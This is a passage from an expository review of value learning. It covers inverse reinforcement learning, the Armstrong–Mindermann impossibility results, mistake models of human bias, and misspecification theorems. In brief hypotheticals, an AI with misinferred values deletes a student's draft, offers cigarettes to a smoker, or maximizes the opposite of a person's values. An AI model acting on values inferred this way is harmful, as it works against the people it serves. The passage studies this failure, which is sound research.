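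All three degenerate pairs produce her policy π. None is a believable account of a person, but all three are close to the lowest complexity possible for a decomposition that produces π. Applying any decomposition's planner to its reward function yields the policy, and this step takes only a trivial amount of extra code, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs little more than the policy and a few extra lines, so it can't be much more complex than the policy.

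Proposition 7 makes this exact. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that produces her policy, whatever it is. Apply p to R to get π, turn π into the planner that always returns it, and attach the zero reward. If these steps add at most c bits to any program, then the complexity K of the result satisfies

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The explanation that gives the woman no values is therefore at most c bits more complex than the simplest explanation of her behavior. Nearly the same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs.

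Proposition 8 concerns the sensible decomposition, the one that matches human judgments about what she wants and where she goes wrong. If that decomposition is (p, R), then (−p, −R) also produces her policy, and the two differ in complexity by at most c bits because the second needs only two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes her values from their exact opposite, and an AI that maximized −R would aim for the outcomes she values least.

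Both propositions depend on the programming language. A language could use the single character "0" for the sensible pair and require a very long program for every other pair. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language. They list the elementary steps used in the constructions, such as applying a planner to a reward function, attaching a zero, or reversing two signs. A language is c-reasonable if no construction built from these steps adds more than c bits to any pair. It is reasonable if c is, in their words, "intuitively low enough". They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

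This leaves some room for doubt, because two pairs "within c bits" of each other can still differ in complexity. A learner that follows the usual form of Occam's razor halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would favor the simpler pair by a factor of about a million. The NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted draft gave no upper limit on its constant, and the published version still gives no number. For the reversed pair, though, the difference is probably tiny in ordinary languages. An instruction to take the lowest score is as short as one to take the highest, and a list of scores is about as long with its signs reversed. The learner would prefer the right pair only if somebody had designed its language to favor that pair.

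Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One might count running time as well as program length, since a real brain has to work quickly, but Proposition 7 also holds for two standard measures of this kind, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. The greedy planner can be slow because it must score all ten actions to choose among ten, and R_π runs her whole policy for each score. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how to avoid this repetition. If the planner receives the reward function's program, and not only its scores, it can check whether the program merely runs π and compares the result with the action being scored. If so, the planner runs π once and returns the answer. The planner that ignores all rewards is already fast.

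Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Some people suggested requiring the two to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could divide the possible states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each, splitting the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion the rule requires. Shah, who reposted Armstrong's essay in a series on value learning, found the proof suggestive but cautioned that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every technique that machine learning uses to favor simple models.

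This argument does not defeat Occam's razor everywhere. In physics, one could also replace the known laws with a single law that lists every event in history, starting from an empty universe. But physicists can test such a law by running a new experiment, and they care about the laws and the starting conditions together, since both are needed to predict what happens. A learner that already knows everything the woman would do has no further experiment to run, and it keeps only the reward function from its explanation of her behavior. If the signs of the planner and the reward function are both reversed, the predictions stay the same, but an AI that discards the planner and maximizes the reward function will pursue the opposite of what she values.

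### What remains a conjecture

Neither proposition identifies the simplest decomposition, which might be the sensible one. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behavior contained something like her values and something like her habits. The degenerate pairs start from her behavior, so they would have to contain that program too, and each would be slightly longer. A learner that strictly preferred the shortest program would then find the sensible pair first.

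Armstrong and Mindermann think this is not so. Their Conjecture 9 is that the complexity of a sensible decomposition is not close to the minimum. They argue for this claim but do not prove it, which is easy to miss because the paper's informal summary of its main result lists it alongside the proved claims. They could hardly prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and that definition would probably solve the whole problem. The submitted draft had assumed something similar in order to prove a theorem. The NIPS reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and unjustified, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

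One argument for the conjecture is that human irrationality is extremely detailed. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition has to specify how strong the effect is for each product and each person, and do the same for every other bias. People easily notice when a friend is being irrational, but this skill, like other social skills, is very hard to program.

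All this shows that a sensible decomposition is complex, but that doesn't settle the conjecture, because the woman's policy is complex too. The policy already contains the price she would offer for any product after seeing any number, but not the judgment that some part of that price is an error. The conjecture is true if those judgments add a lot of information to the policy, and false if some short program could work them out from it.

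Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. They cite a comparison of Americans and Indians, who explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. A particular decomposition would thus carry information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it, and the woman's policy contains none of this information.

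More recent evidence suggests somewhat more agreement. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them make choices between lotteries that could violate those axioms. When a participant's choices conflicted with the axioms they had selected, they could reconsider both. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. For these people, a simple rule does identify some mistakes. But the axioms only require choices to be consistent with one another. A person with the opposite values and an anti-rational planner would make the same choices, so her choices would satisfy the axioms equally well.

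Disagreement between judges also doesn't show that a learner needs enough information to single out one decomposition. If a million different decompositions would each satisfy some reasonable person, singling out one of them takes about 20 bits, but a learner that can use any of them doesn't need those bits. It still needs the information that separates the million from the rest, and nobody has measured how much that is.

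The last argument is that philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years, and economists for a shorter time, without finding a simple way to infer values from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof. It is weak evidence, since many simple laws of nature also took a long time to find.

Gorman and Armstrong later stated the result in terms of information, as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures how uncertain an observer is about each quantity. The inequality holds whenever more than one decomposition with nonzero probability fits the same policy, because an observer who learns π still doesn't know which decomposition is correct. It doesn't settle the conjecture, because H measures uncertainty over the whole range of possibilities, while the conjecture is about how long a program the sensible pair needs.

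The conjecture is plausible but unproved. If it is false, Occam's razor might select the sensible pair, but Proposition 8 still applies. The pair with the correct values would then be only a few bits simpler than the pair with exactly opposite values, which is a poor safeguard for an AI more capable than the people it serves.

### Objections

People infer one another's values all the time, and markets and friendships depend on it, so a theorem showing that this was impossible would have to be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people who succeed must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. The reply is sound, and it gives some grounds for hope. If ordinary people hold these assumptions, then the assumptions exist and a human brain can store them. But they may work only among people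 who are alike, as one reader of Armstrong's essay suggested, and observers can agree about a person's values and still be wrong.

Another reader thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The reversed reward function implies that he wanted to be stabbed, so this one example seemed enough to discard it, and he thought a large set of such examples would discard most other dangerous candidates. Armstrong agreed that ruling out any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information. But he expected a great many of the remaining candidates to be simpler than the right one, and thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The reader replied that each example removes a large region of possibilities, so the learner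 could generalize from a data set of reasonable size. They did not settle the matter, and nobody has shown how much information would be enough.

Besides the behavior itself, the sandwich example relies on the assumption that making the sandwich was not a mistake. That assumption is obvious in this case, but others that sound equally obvious can go wrong. For example, the learner might assume that people are at least better than chance at getting what they want. A participant in the same discussion asked what would happen if human activity, through effects that nobody yet understands, was making a dystopia more likely than random activity would. Under that assumption, the AI would have to infer that people want the dystopia.

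Logic alone can't show that even a circular series of trades is a mistake. One reader imagined a person who trades tokens of types A and E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. She ends up where she started, but without the E. If she later gives up an A to get ten Es, then Es clearly matter to her, and the earlier trades look like a bias. But as the reader acknowledged, this conclusion assumes that trading has no value in itself. If she enjoys haggling, the trades may have been worth losing an E.

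Theorem 1 concerns decompositions that only have to match a person's behavior, so it doesn't rule out learning more about their values from how the brain produces that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

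Alice stays in the hand. If she wants the money, she must have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she wants Bob, she must have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Both explanations fit her behavior, but they correspond to different algorithms. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and stays in when it is below one half. Reading the algorithm would show whether she wants the money or Bob.

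In practice one could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting her play would again require assumptions about her. Reading her algorithm requires them too. The algorithm helps only if a variable labeled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and a human brain has no labels. The three-button agent's complete algorithm is known and fits in a few lines, yet one can't tell from it whether the observer's button coerces the agent, frees it or changes what it enjoys. Evidence from the brain can therefore narrow the choice of decomposition, but only with a theory of which processes count as wanting and which count as error.

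### The parallel in economics

Economists met a related problem earlier. They traditionally judge what is good for people by revealed preference, assuming that people choose rationally and inferring their preferences from their choices. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proved that observed choices cannot rule out any situation as the one that makes a person happiest, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people.

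The proof relies on the possibility that a person's happiness depends on the options she had as well as the one she took. In a deliberately extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Her choices can't rule this out. Offering her a choice between having the option of cake and not having it doesn't help, because that offer already gives her a way to get the cake. More realistically, a person who always shares her money when asked may enjoy the chance to give, or she may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked.

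Kőszegi and Rabin's result is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but not the same. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person is rational, so her choice shows which of the available options is best for her, but not whether she is better off with one set of options than with another. This resembles the freedom to add value to whole states, which remains in IRL even when people make no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of rationality, and without it a choice doesn't even show which available option is better.

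The two economists' paper *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* is the closer match. It observes that any combination of behavior and conclusions about well-being is consistent with rationality, because some odd enough set of preferences will always fit. The economists take this as a reason to add sensible assumptions and use choices to infer preferences and mistakes together.

Their example is a woman betting on a fair coin. When she has seen no flips, she takes the bet with the higher payoffs. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She accepts lower payoffs overall to win more on tails. After three tails she does the reverse. Assuming her liking for money doesn't depend on the flips, she must believe that the other side is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. An observer who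 knows this can infer which fruit she prefers from her bets on fruit. Suppose that after three heads she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She expects tails and chose the bet that pays oranges on tails, so she likes oranges more, although because of her mistake she gets one piece of fruit fewer whichever side comes up.

The inference depends entirely on the assumption about money. Without it, one could suppose that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Most people would find that far-fetched, as do Kőszegi and Rabin, but common sense doesn't always choose between theories of a mistake so easily. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would commit herself to doing so if she could, but asks for them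 when the time comes. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain in advance. In that case her later choice serves her better, and an AI attending the birth would have to give her the anesthetic. Or perhaps she lacked the self-control to carry out what she really wanted, and the AI would have to withhold it.

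## Supplying a model of human mistakes

An AI attending the woman in labor would need a mistake model, an assumption about how people's choices depart from what would serve their values. It can't infer one from her behavior alone, so the most direct remedy is for its designers to specify one. This specifies some or all of the planner and leaves the AI to infer the reward function.

### Noisy rationality

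The usual mistake model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula from physics, in which people err less often when more is at stake. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value to a person of taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. The probability that she takes a is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. The number β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. If she has only two options, the difference in value between them is the logarithm of her odds of choosing one over the other, divided by β.

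Suppose a woman passes a sweet shop 100 times and buys sweets 90 times. Let leaving be worth 0 to her and β be 1. Her odds of buying are 9 to 1, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that buying is worth ln 9, or about +2.2.

Now add a habit to the mistake model. On a share h of occasions she buys without choosing, and on the rest she is noisily rational. The habit always ends in a purchase, so all 10 refusals must have been real choices. Only some of the 90 purchases were, and the inferred value of buying is

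v = ln((0.9 − h) / 0.1).

| Occasions decided by habit | Purchases she chose | Refusals she chose | Inferred value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | ln 9 ≈ +2.2 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | ln 4 ≈ +1.4 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | ln 1 = 0 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.7 |

Every row predicts that she buys sweets exactly 90% of the time. Yet an AI shopping for her would always buy them if it assumed no habit, and never buy them if it assumed a habit that decides 85% of occasions. As the assumed share approaches 90%, the inferred value of sweets falls without limit. Because the rows all predict the same behavior, choosing one decomposition over another is a normative assumption.

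A wrong β does less damage. With β = 2, the value in the first row would be 1.1, but buying would still be better than leaving. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β selectively in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It lowers β for the judgments that a cognitive bias probably affected, so that they count for less. In the sweet shop, this would work if the learner knew which 85 purchases were habitual. Setting β to zero for those would leave 5 purchases and 10 refusals, and the learner would infer the right sign. Lowering β equally for all hundred occasions would only make the inferred value larger.

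Noisy rationality is also an odd description of a limited mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person could err in exactly these proportions only if she knew the exact value of every action. The paper considers someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that her average loss compared with acting optimally becomes negligible over time, he can discover her preferred action in each situation but cannot, in general, learn how she ranks the others. If he assumes noisy rationality, he can limit the largest error in the reward he infers, depending on how often she visits each situation. He learns more about her values from this stronger assumption, but it is less likely to be true.

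### Models of particular biases

Many human errors are systematic, and a learner that treats them as random can mistake a repeated error for a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward d days away counts for

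1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person takes the $100. Seen from 30 days before, the same two sums are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. When the day comes, she changes her mind.

Such a person may or may not foresee this. The expected value of an action at delay d is

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)],

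where U is the undiscounted value, s′ the next situation, and a′ the action she expects to take there. A "Naive" planner expects her later self to weigh the options as she weighs them today. A "Sophisticated" planner knows that her later self will treat whatever is then closest as immediate, and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference with a small simulated town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A Naive agent who prefers the café takes the shortest route there, passes a donut store, gives in and eats donuts. An agent who simply prefers donuts would go to the other branch, which is closer to the starting point. A Sophisticated agent with preferences similar to the Naive agent's takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

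To work backwards from such a route, the learner considered many possible agents, each with its own values, beliefs, noise level, discount rate and type of planning, and used Bayes' rule to find how probable each was. From the Naive route, it inferred that the agent was either very noisy or Naive. If the agent was Naive, it had to value the café more than the donuts, because it had set out for the café, but not by so much that it could resist the donuts.

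Evans and colleagues then gave similar evidence to people in three experiments:

- 120 people saw one of the two routes, knowing that the agent had accurate beliefs and had gone straight to the café before. They rated several explanations, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the Naive route and avoiding temptation for the Sophisticated one.
- 71 people explained one of the routes in their own words, without knowing the agent's preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. People and the model agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation. Both favored false beliefs and simple preferences over inconsistency, for example that the agent hadn't known the noodle shop was closed.
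- 50 people saw an agent choose the donut store twice and the café once. Of these, 54% inferred that it preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. A model without inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because one number is a share of people and the other is one observer's degree of confidence. The margin of error of 7 points around 54% also includes an even split. The experiments do show that people readily explain choices by temptation and ignorance, and don't just assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one. But agreement with human judges cannot show that the judges were right, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find another standard.

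In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans gave an example of how a learner can misjudge what a person values if it leaves out hyperbolic discounting. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would either write it on the first day or not at all. After she had relaxed for six days, a learner that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the learner treated all her behavior as noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

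More recent models describe biases in more detail. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) used the way people drive to infer which objects on the road they attend to, although the drivers in their large-scale test were simulated agents placed in recorded traffic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people whose foresight varies with the situation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from a person's first demonstrations and from others it specifically requests, and the person may pay attention to different things in the requested ones. The method fits separate rationality parameters to the two sets but assumes the same reward function for both.

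### Biases that reveal more than rationality

A perfectly rational person might seem to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false if the learner knows how the person errs. They started from the standard calculation of long-run value, which repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

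and changed one part at a time. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality. Distorting the probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and distorting the rewards gives an aversion to losses. They also simulated people who care mainly about the best moment of an experience and people who are short-sighted.

The first tests used 20 random worlds with ten situations and two actions each. The learner watched up to 30 steps and had to identify the correct reward function out of 64. For every kind of irrationality except the distorted rewards, a learner that knew the bias did better at some strength of that bias than it did with a rational person, though extreme biases often made inference worse.

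A driving simulation shows how a bias can help a learner infer a person's reward function. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her reward function was, so her driving revealed almost nothing about it. If she planned only three steps ahead, she merged when she cared little about speed but went off the road to overtake when she cared enough about it. Observing the three-step driver gave the learner, on average, about one of the two bits needed to identify her reward function. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases rational behavior contains no information about the reward function while noisily rational behavior determines it completely, because the frequency of errors reveals how much better one option is than another.

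The same experiments showed that a learner that didn't know the bias and wrongly assumed noisy rationality could end up with a worse estimate than it had before watching anyone. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world might walk to a small reward nearby because she never considers a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes she weighed both will conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

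Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model was often enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. But an approximate model isn't always enough. In the sweet shop, a learner that knows the bias is a habit can still get the sign wrong if it misjudges the habit's strength by a few points.

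All these people were simulated because the experimenters had to know their values already to measure how well a learner recovered them. Finding out real people's values would itself require a mistake model, so any attempt to check a mistake model faces the same problem.

### Learning the planner together with the reward

If nobody can list all human biases, a learner might discover them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They described a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She has probably underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behavior to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a helpful AI might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

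Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so that the learner could combine evidence from many tasks. The pair with both signs reversed would still fit, so to exclude it they tried assuming either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The planner in their experiments was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. In one method, the learner trained this network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It then kept the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 other tasks, adjusted the reward until the predicted behavior matched the person's. The other method used no known rewards from the person. It started by assuming the person was near-optimal, training the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the network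 and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

The tests used grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or penalty. The 12 simulated people included an optimal planner, hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and overconfident and underconfident planners, each with and without random noise. The table shows the share of the greatest possible reward that an AI would obtain by acting perfectly on what the learner had inferred.

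| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal person | Noisily rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
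| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But Shah and colleagues thought the loss from using an imprecise neural network "dwarfed" this benefit, because an exact planner reached 98.1% with an optimal person. This holds for people without random noise, but on average over all 12 people the exact planner did worse than both learning methods, because it failed badly with some of the noisy ones.

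The fifth row matters more for ambitious value learning. Without the initial assumption of near-optimality, the learner obtained almost nothing, even though it predicted people better. In new grid worlds with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the learner that had started with that assumption. An engineer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about values.

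Newer methods have largely removed the practical obstacle of the imprecise planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behavior. One part of the network summarizes a person's behavior, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any situation. Training minimizes the difference between predicted and true rewards over many tasks. The method came close to the best possible score on the test by Shah and colleagues. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations, as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. It can also learn from gestures that indicate a goal without pursuing it.

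Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the method makes the best inference that the behavior permits, without anyone having to describe how people err. But the training data must contain the true rewards, and people must behave the same way when the system is in use as they did during training. If training minimizes squared error, the prediction converges on the average reward among people in the training data who behaved the same way. If the woman who loves sweets and the woman who buys them from habit otherwise behaved alike, the system would therefore give both the same estimate, somewhere between their true values.

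An experimenter can obtain true rewards for a simple task by telling people what to aim for. But nobody has a set of people whose true reward functions are known when the task is to learn the values a superintelligent AI should pursue. The other assumption, that people are near-optimal, is plausible at most in the narrow domains for which Christiano made an exception. Even the assumption that people always plan in the same way is strong, as Shah and colleagues acknowledged, since people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

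### When the mistake model is false

Misspecification occurs when the assumed model of a person is false in a way that can distort the inferred values. Steinhardt and Evans described how easily this happens even to a learner with a reasonable account of human biases:

- The learner may misjudge what the person did. If somebody attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, a program that labels the blow as a deliberate action has already adopted a contentious theory of what reveals his values.
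- It may misjudge what the person knew. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to want only a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her password may seem to enjoy resetting it.
- It may miss a long-term plan. Internet companies have many short records of many people, but few that follow one person from the first evening of study to the examination and the job that results from it.

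A learner can misinterpret a long-term plan even when it observes the whole plan. Suppose a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. The theory that she is working toward the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%, and the learner would then prefer the wrong theory. The learner would also expect her to continue with the boring task if offered a shortcut.

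Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to object that the details of her work would reveal its purpose, but they were not reassured. They compared the problem to language modeling, where researchers had expected models that represented grammatical structure to predict words better than models that treated text as a simple sequence. When Steinhardt and Evans wrote, the simpler models were predicting better.

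Every model of people is somewhat wrong, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem in support of each answer. They described the reward function by parameters θ and measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

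In the pessimistic theorem, the person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are exactly those the learner observed. Yet the learner's squared error in θ for this person is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the observed actions. These narrow spikes hardly affect her overall behavior, but they determine what the learner infers. Hong and colleagues considered such a person unlikely to exist.

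Their optimistic theorem excludes her. It requires the probabilities of actions to change smoothly with θ, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla. If the true policy π* and the assumed policy π̃ both satisfy this condition with strength c, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))],

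where θ* is the true set of parameters and θ̃ the inferred one. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the values. Hong and colleagues gave a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, but found the expected pattern in several simulations. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-optimal player toward an imitation of these people, the learner's estimate of where the landing pad was improved steadily.

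This supports the hope that better psychology will lead to better value learning, but only if the psychology better predicts what a person does given what she really values, since both policies on the right-hand side of the inequality use the true parameters θ*. Suppose buying sweets is really worth −0.7 to the woman and habit decides 85% of occasions. Given her true value, a model without the habit predicts that she buys one time in three, but she buys nine times in ten, a divergence of about 0.7. The learner doesn't have her true value, so it fits a value of +2.2. At that value the same model predicts her purchases perfectly, and the divergence doesn't appear as prediction error. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, the researchers could move their model in the right direction because they knew where the pad was.

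### Which errors a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly which false assumptions are harmless for the standard models. They counted an inferred reward function as good enough if it had the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

- A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.
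- A learner that assumes noisy rationality finds the right best policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β.
- A learner that assumes people maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the theorem by Cao and colleagues, ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in the size of the bonus.

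If habit decides half of the occasions for the woman in the sweet shop, buying is still both her best and her most frequent action. A learner that ignores the habit estimates the value of buying at +2.2 instead of +1.4, but still makes the right choice for her. If habit decides 85% of the occasions, buying is still her most frequent action but no longer her best, so the learner chooses wrongly. Assuming noisy rationality is therefore safe for errors that people make less than half the time in a choice between two options. It fails for addictions, procrastination and other errors that people make more often than not, where they would benefit most from an AI that could detect the mistake.

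None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, as they had presumed it would in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies alike, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

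Potential shaping explains why. Adding the change in a potential Φ is harmless only if it is discounted at the person's own rate. If her discount factor is really γ₂ but the learner assumes γ₁, the addition that the learner regards as harmless is

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless, but the rest is an extra reward for arriving in s′. If the two discount factors differ by 0.001 and the potential of some state is a million, the extra reward is 1,000, which can outweigh everything the person cares about. An error about the consequences of actions has a similar effect. A reward function could add a million for ordering the dish of the day when it is fish and subtract a million when it is meat. These would cancel on average if each came up exactly half the time, but if fish actually comes up 50.1% of the time, ordering the dish earns an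 average extra reward of 2,000.

Skalse and Abate also proved that under any continuous model of behavior, a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, a person who values sweets at +0.01 buys them 50.25% of the time, and a person who values them at −0.01 buys them 49.75% of the time, so their behavior is almost identical even though their preferences are opposite. Confusing the two would do either person very little harm, but the distance measure doesn't account for how strongly people care, so it treats their preferences as completely different.

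These results and the optimistic theorem seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, which excludes arbitrarily large potentials, and assume that only one set of parameters fits the evidence best. Skalse and Abate object that the evidence rarely singles out one reward function. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a tiny reward function and its opposite are close by that measure.

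The optimistic result is also less useful for patient people than it first appears. Hong and colleagues proved that an error in the discount factor changes the divergence between the policies by at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, this limit is about 36. Since a divergence of 0.7 was already enough to reverse the value of sweets, a limit of 36 guarantees nothing. The actual error might be much smaller, as it was in the simulations.

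The worst cases require strange reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer could exclude these in advance, but warn that the true reward function must remain among those allowed. They also recommend examining the learned function carefully and combining behavior with other sources of evidence.

Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in which better prediction would not help. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he denies the danger or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined circumstances, including the one where the treatment exists. An AI that accepted this theory might offer him cigarettes at random moments. People who know something about addiction would also consider the theory that he smokes without valuing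 it. Steinhardt and Evans doubted that anyone could easily turn that knowledge into formal assumptions.

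## Drawing assumptions from speech, regret, the brain and language models

People make judgments like those about Bob's smoking every day, about strangers, friends and themselves, and they often agree, even if nobody can easily formalize what they understand. A designer could therefore try to take the missing assumptions from these judgments instead of writing a mistake model.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two decompositions that lead to the same policy. A learner can use it in two equivalent ways. It can give the two decompositions different prior probabilities, or it can shift probability from one to the other when it sees a certain kind of evidence, such as an expression of regret. Sometimes only one of these methods is practical to compute.

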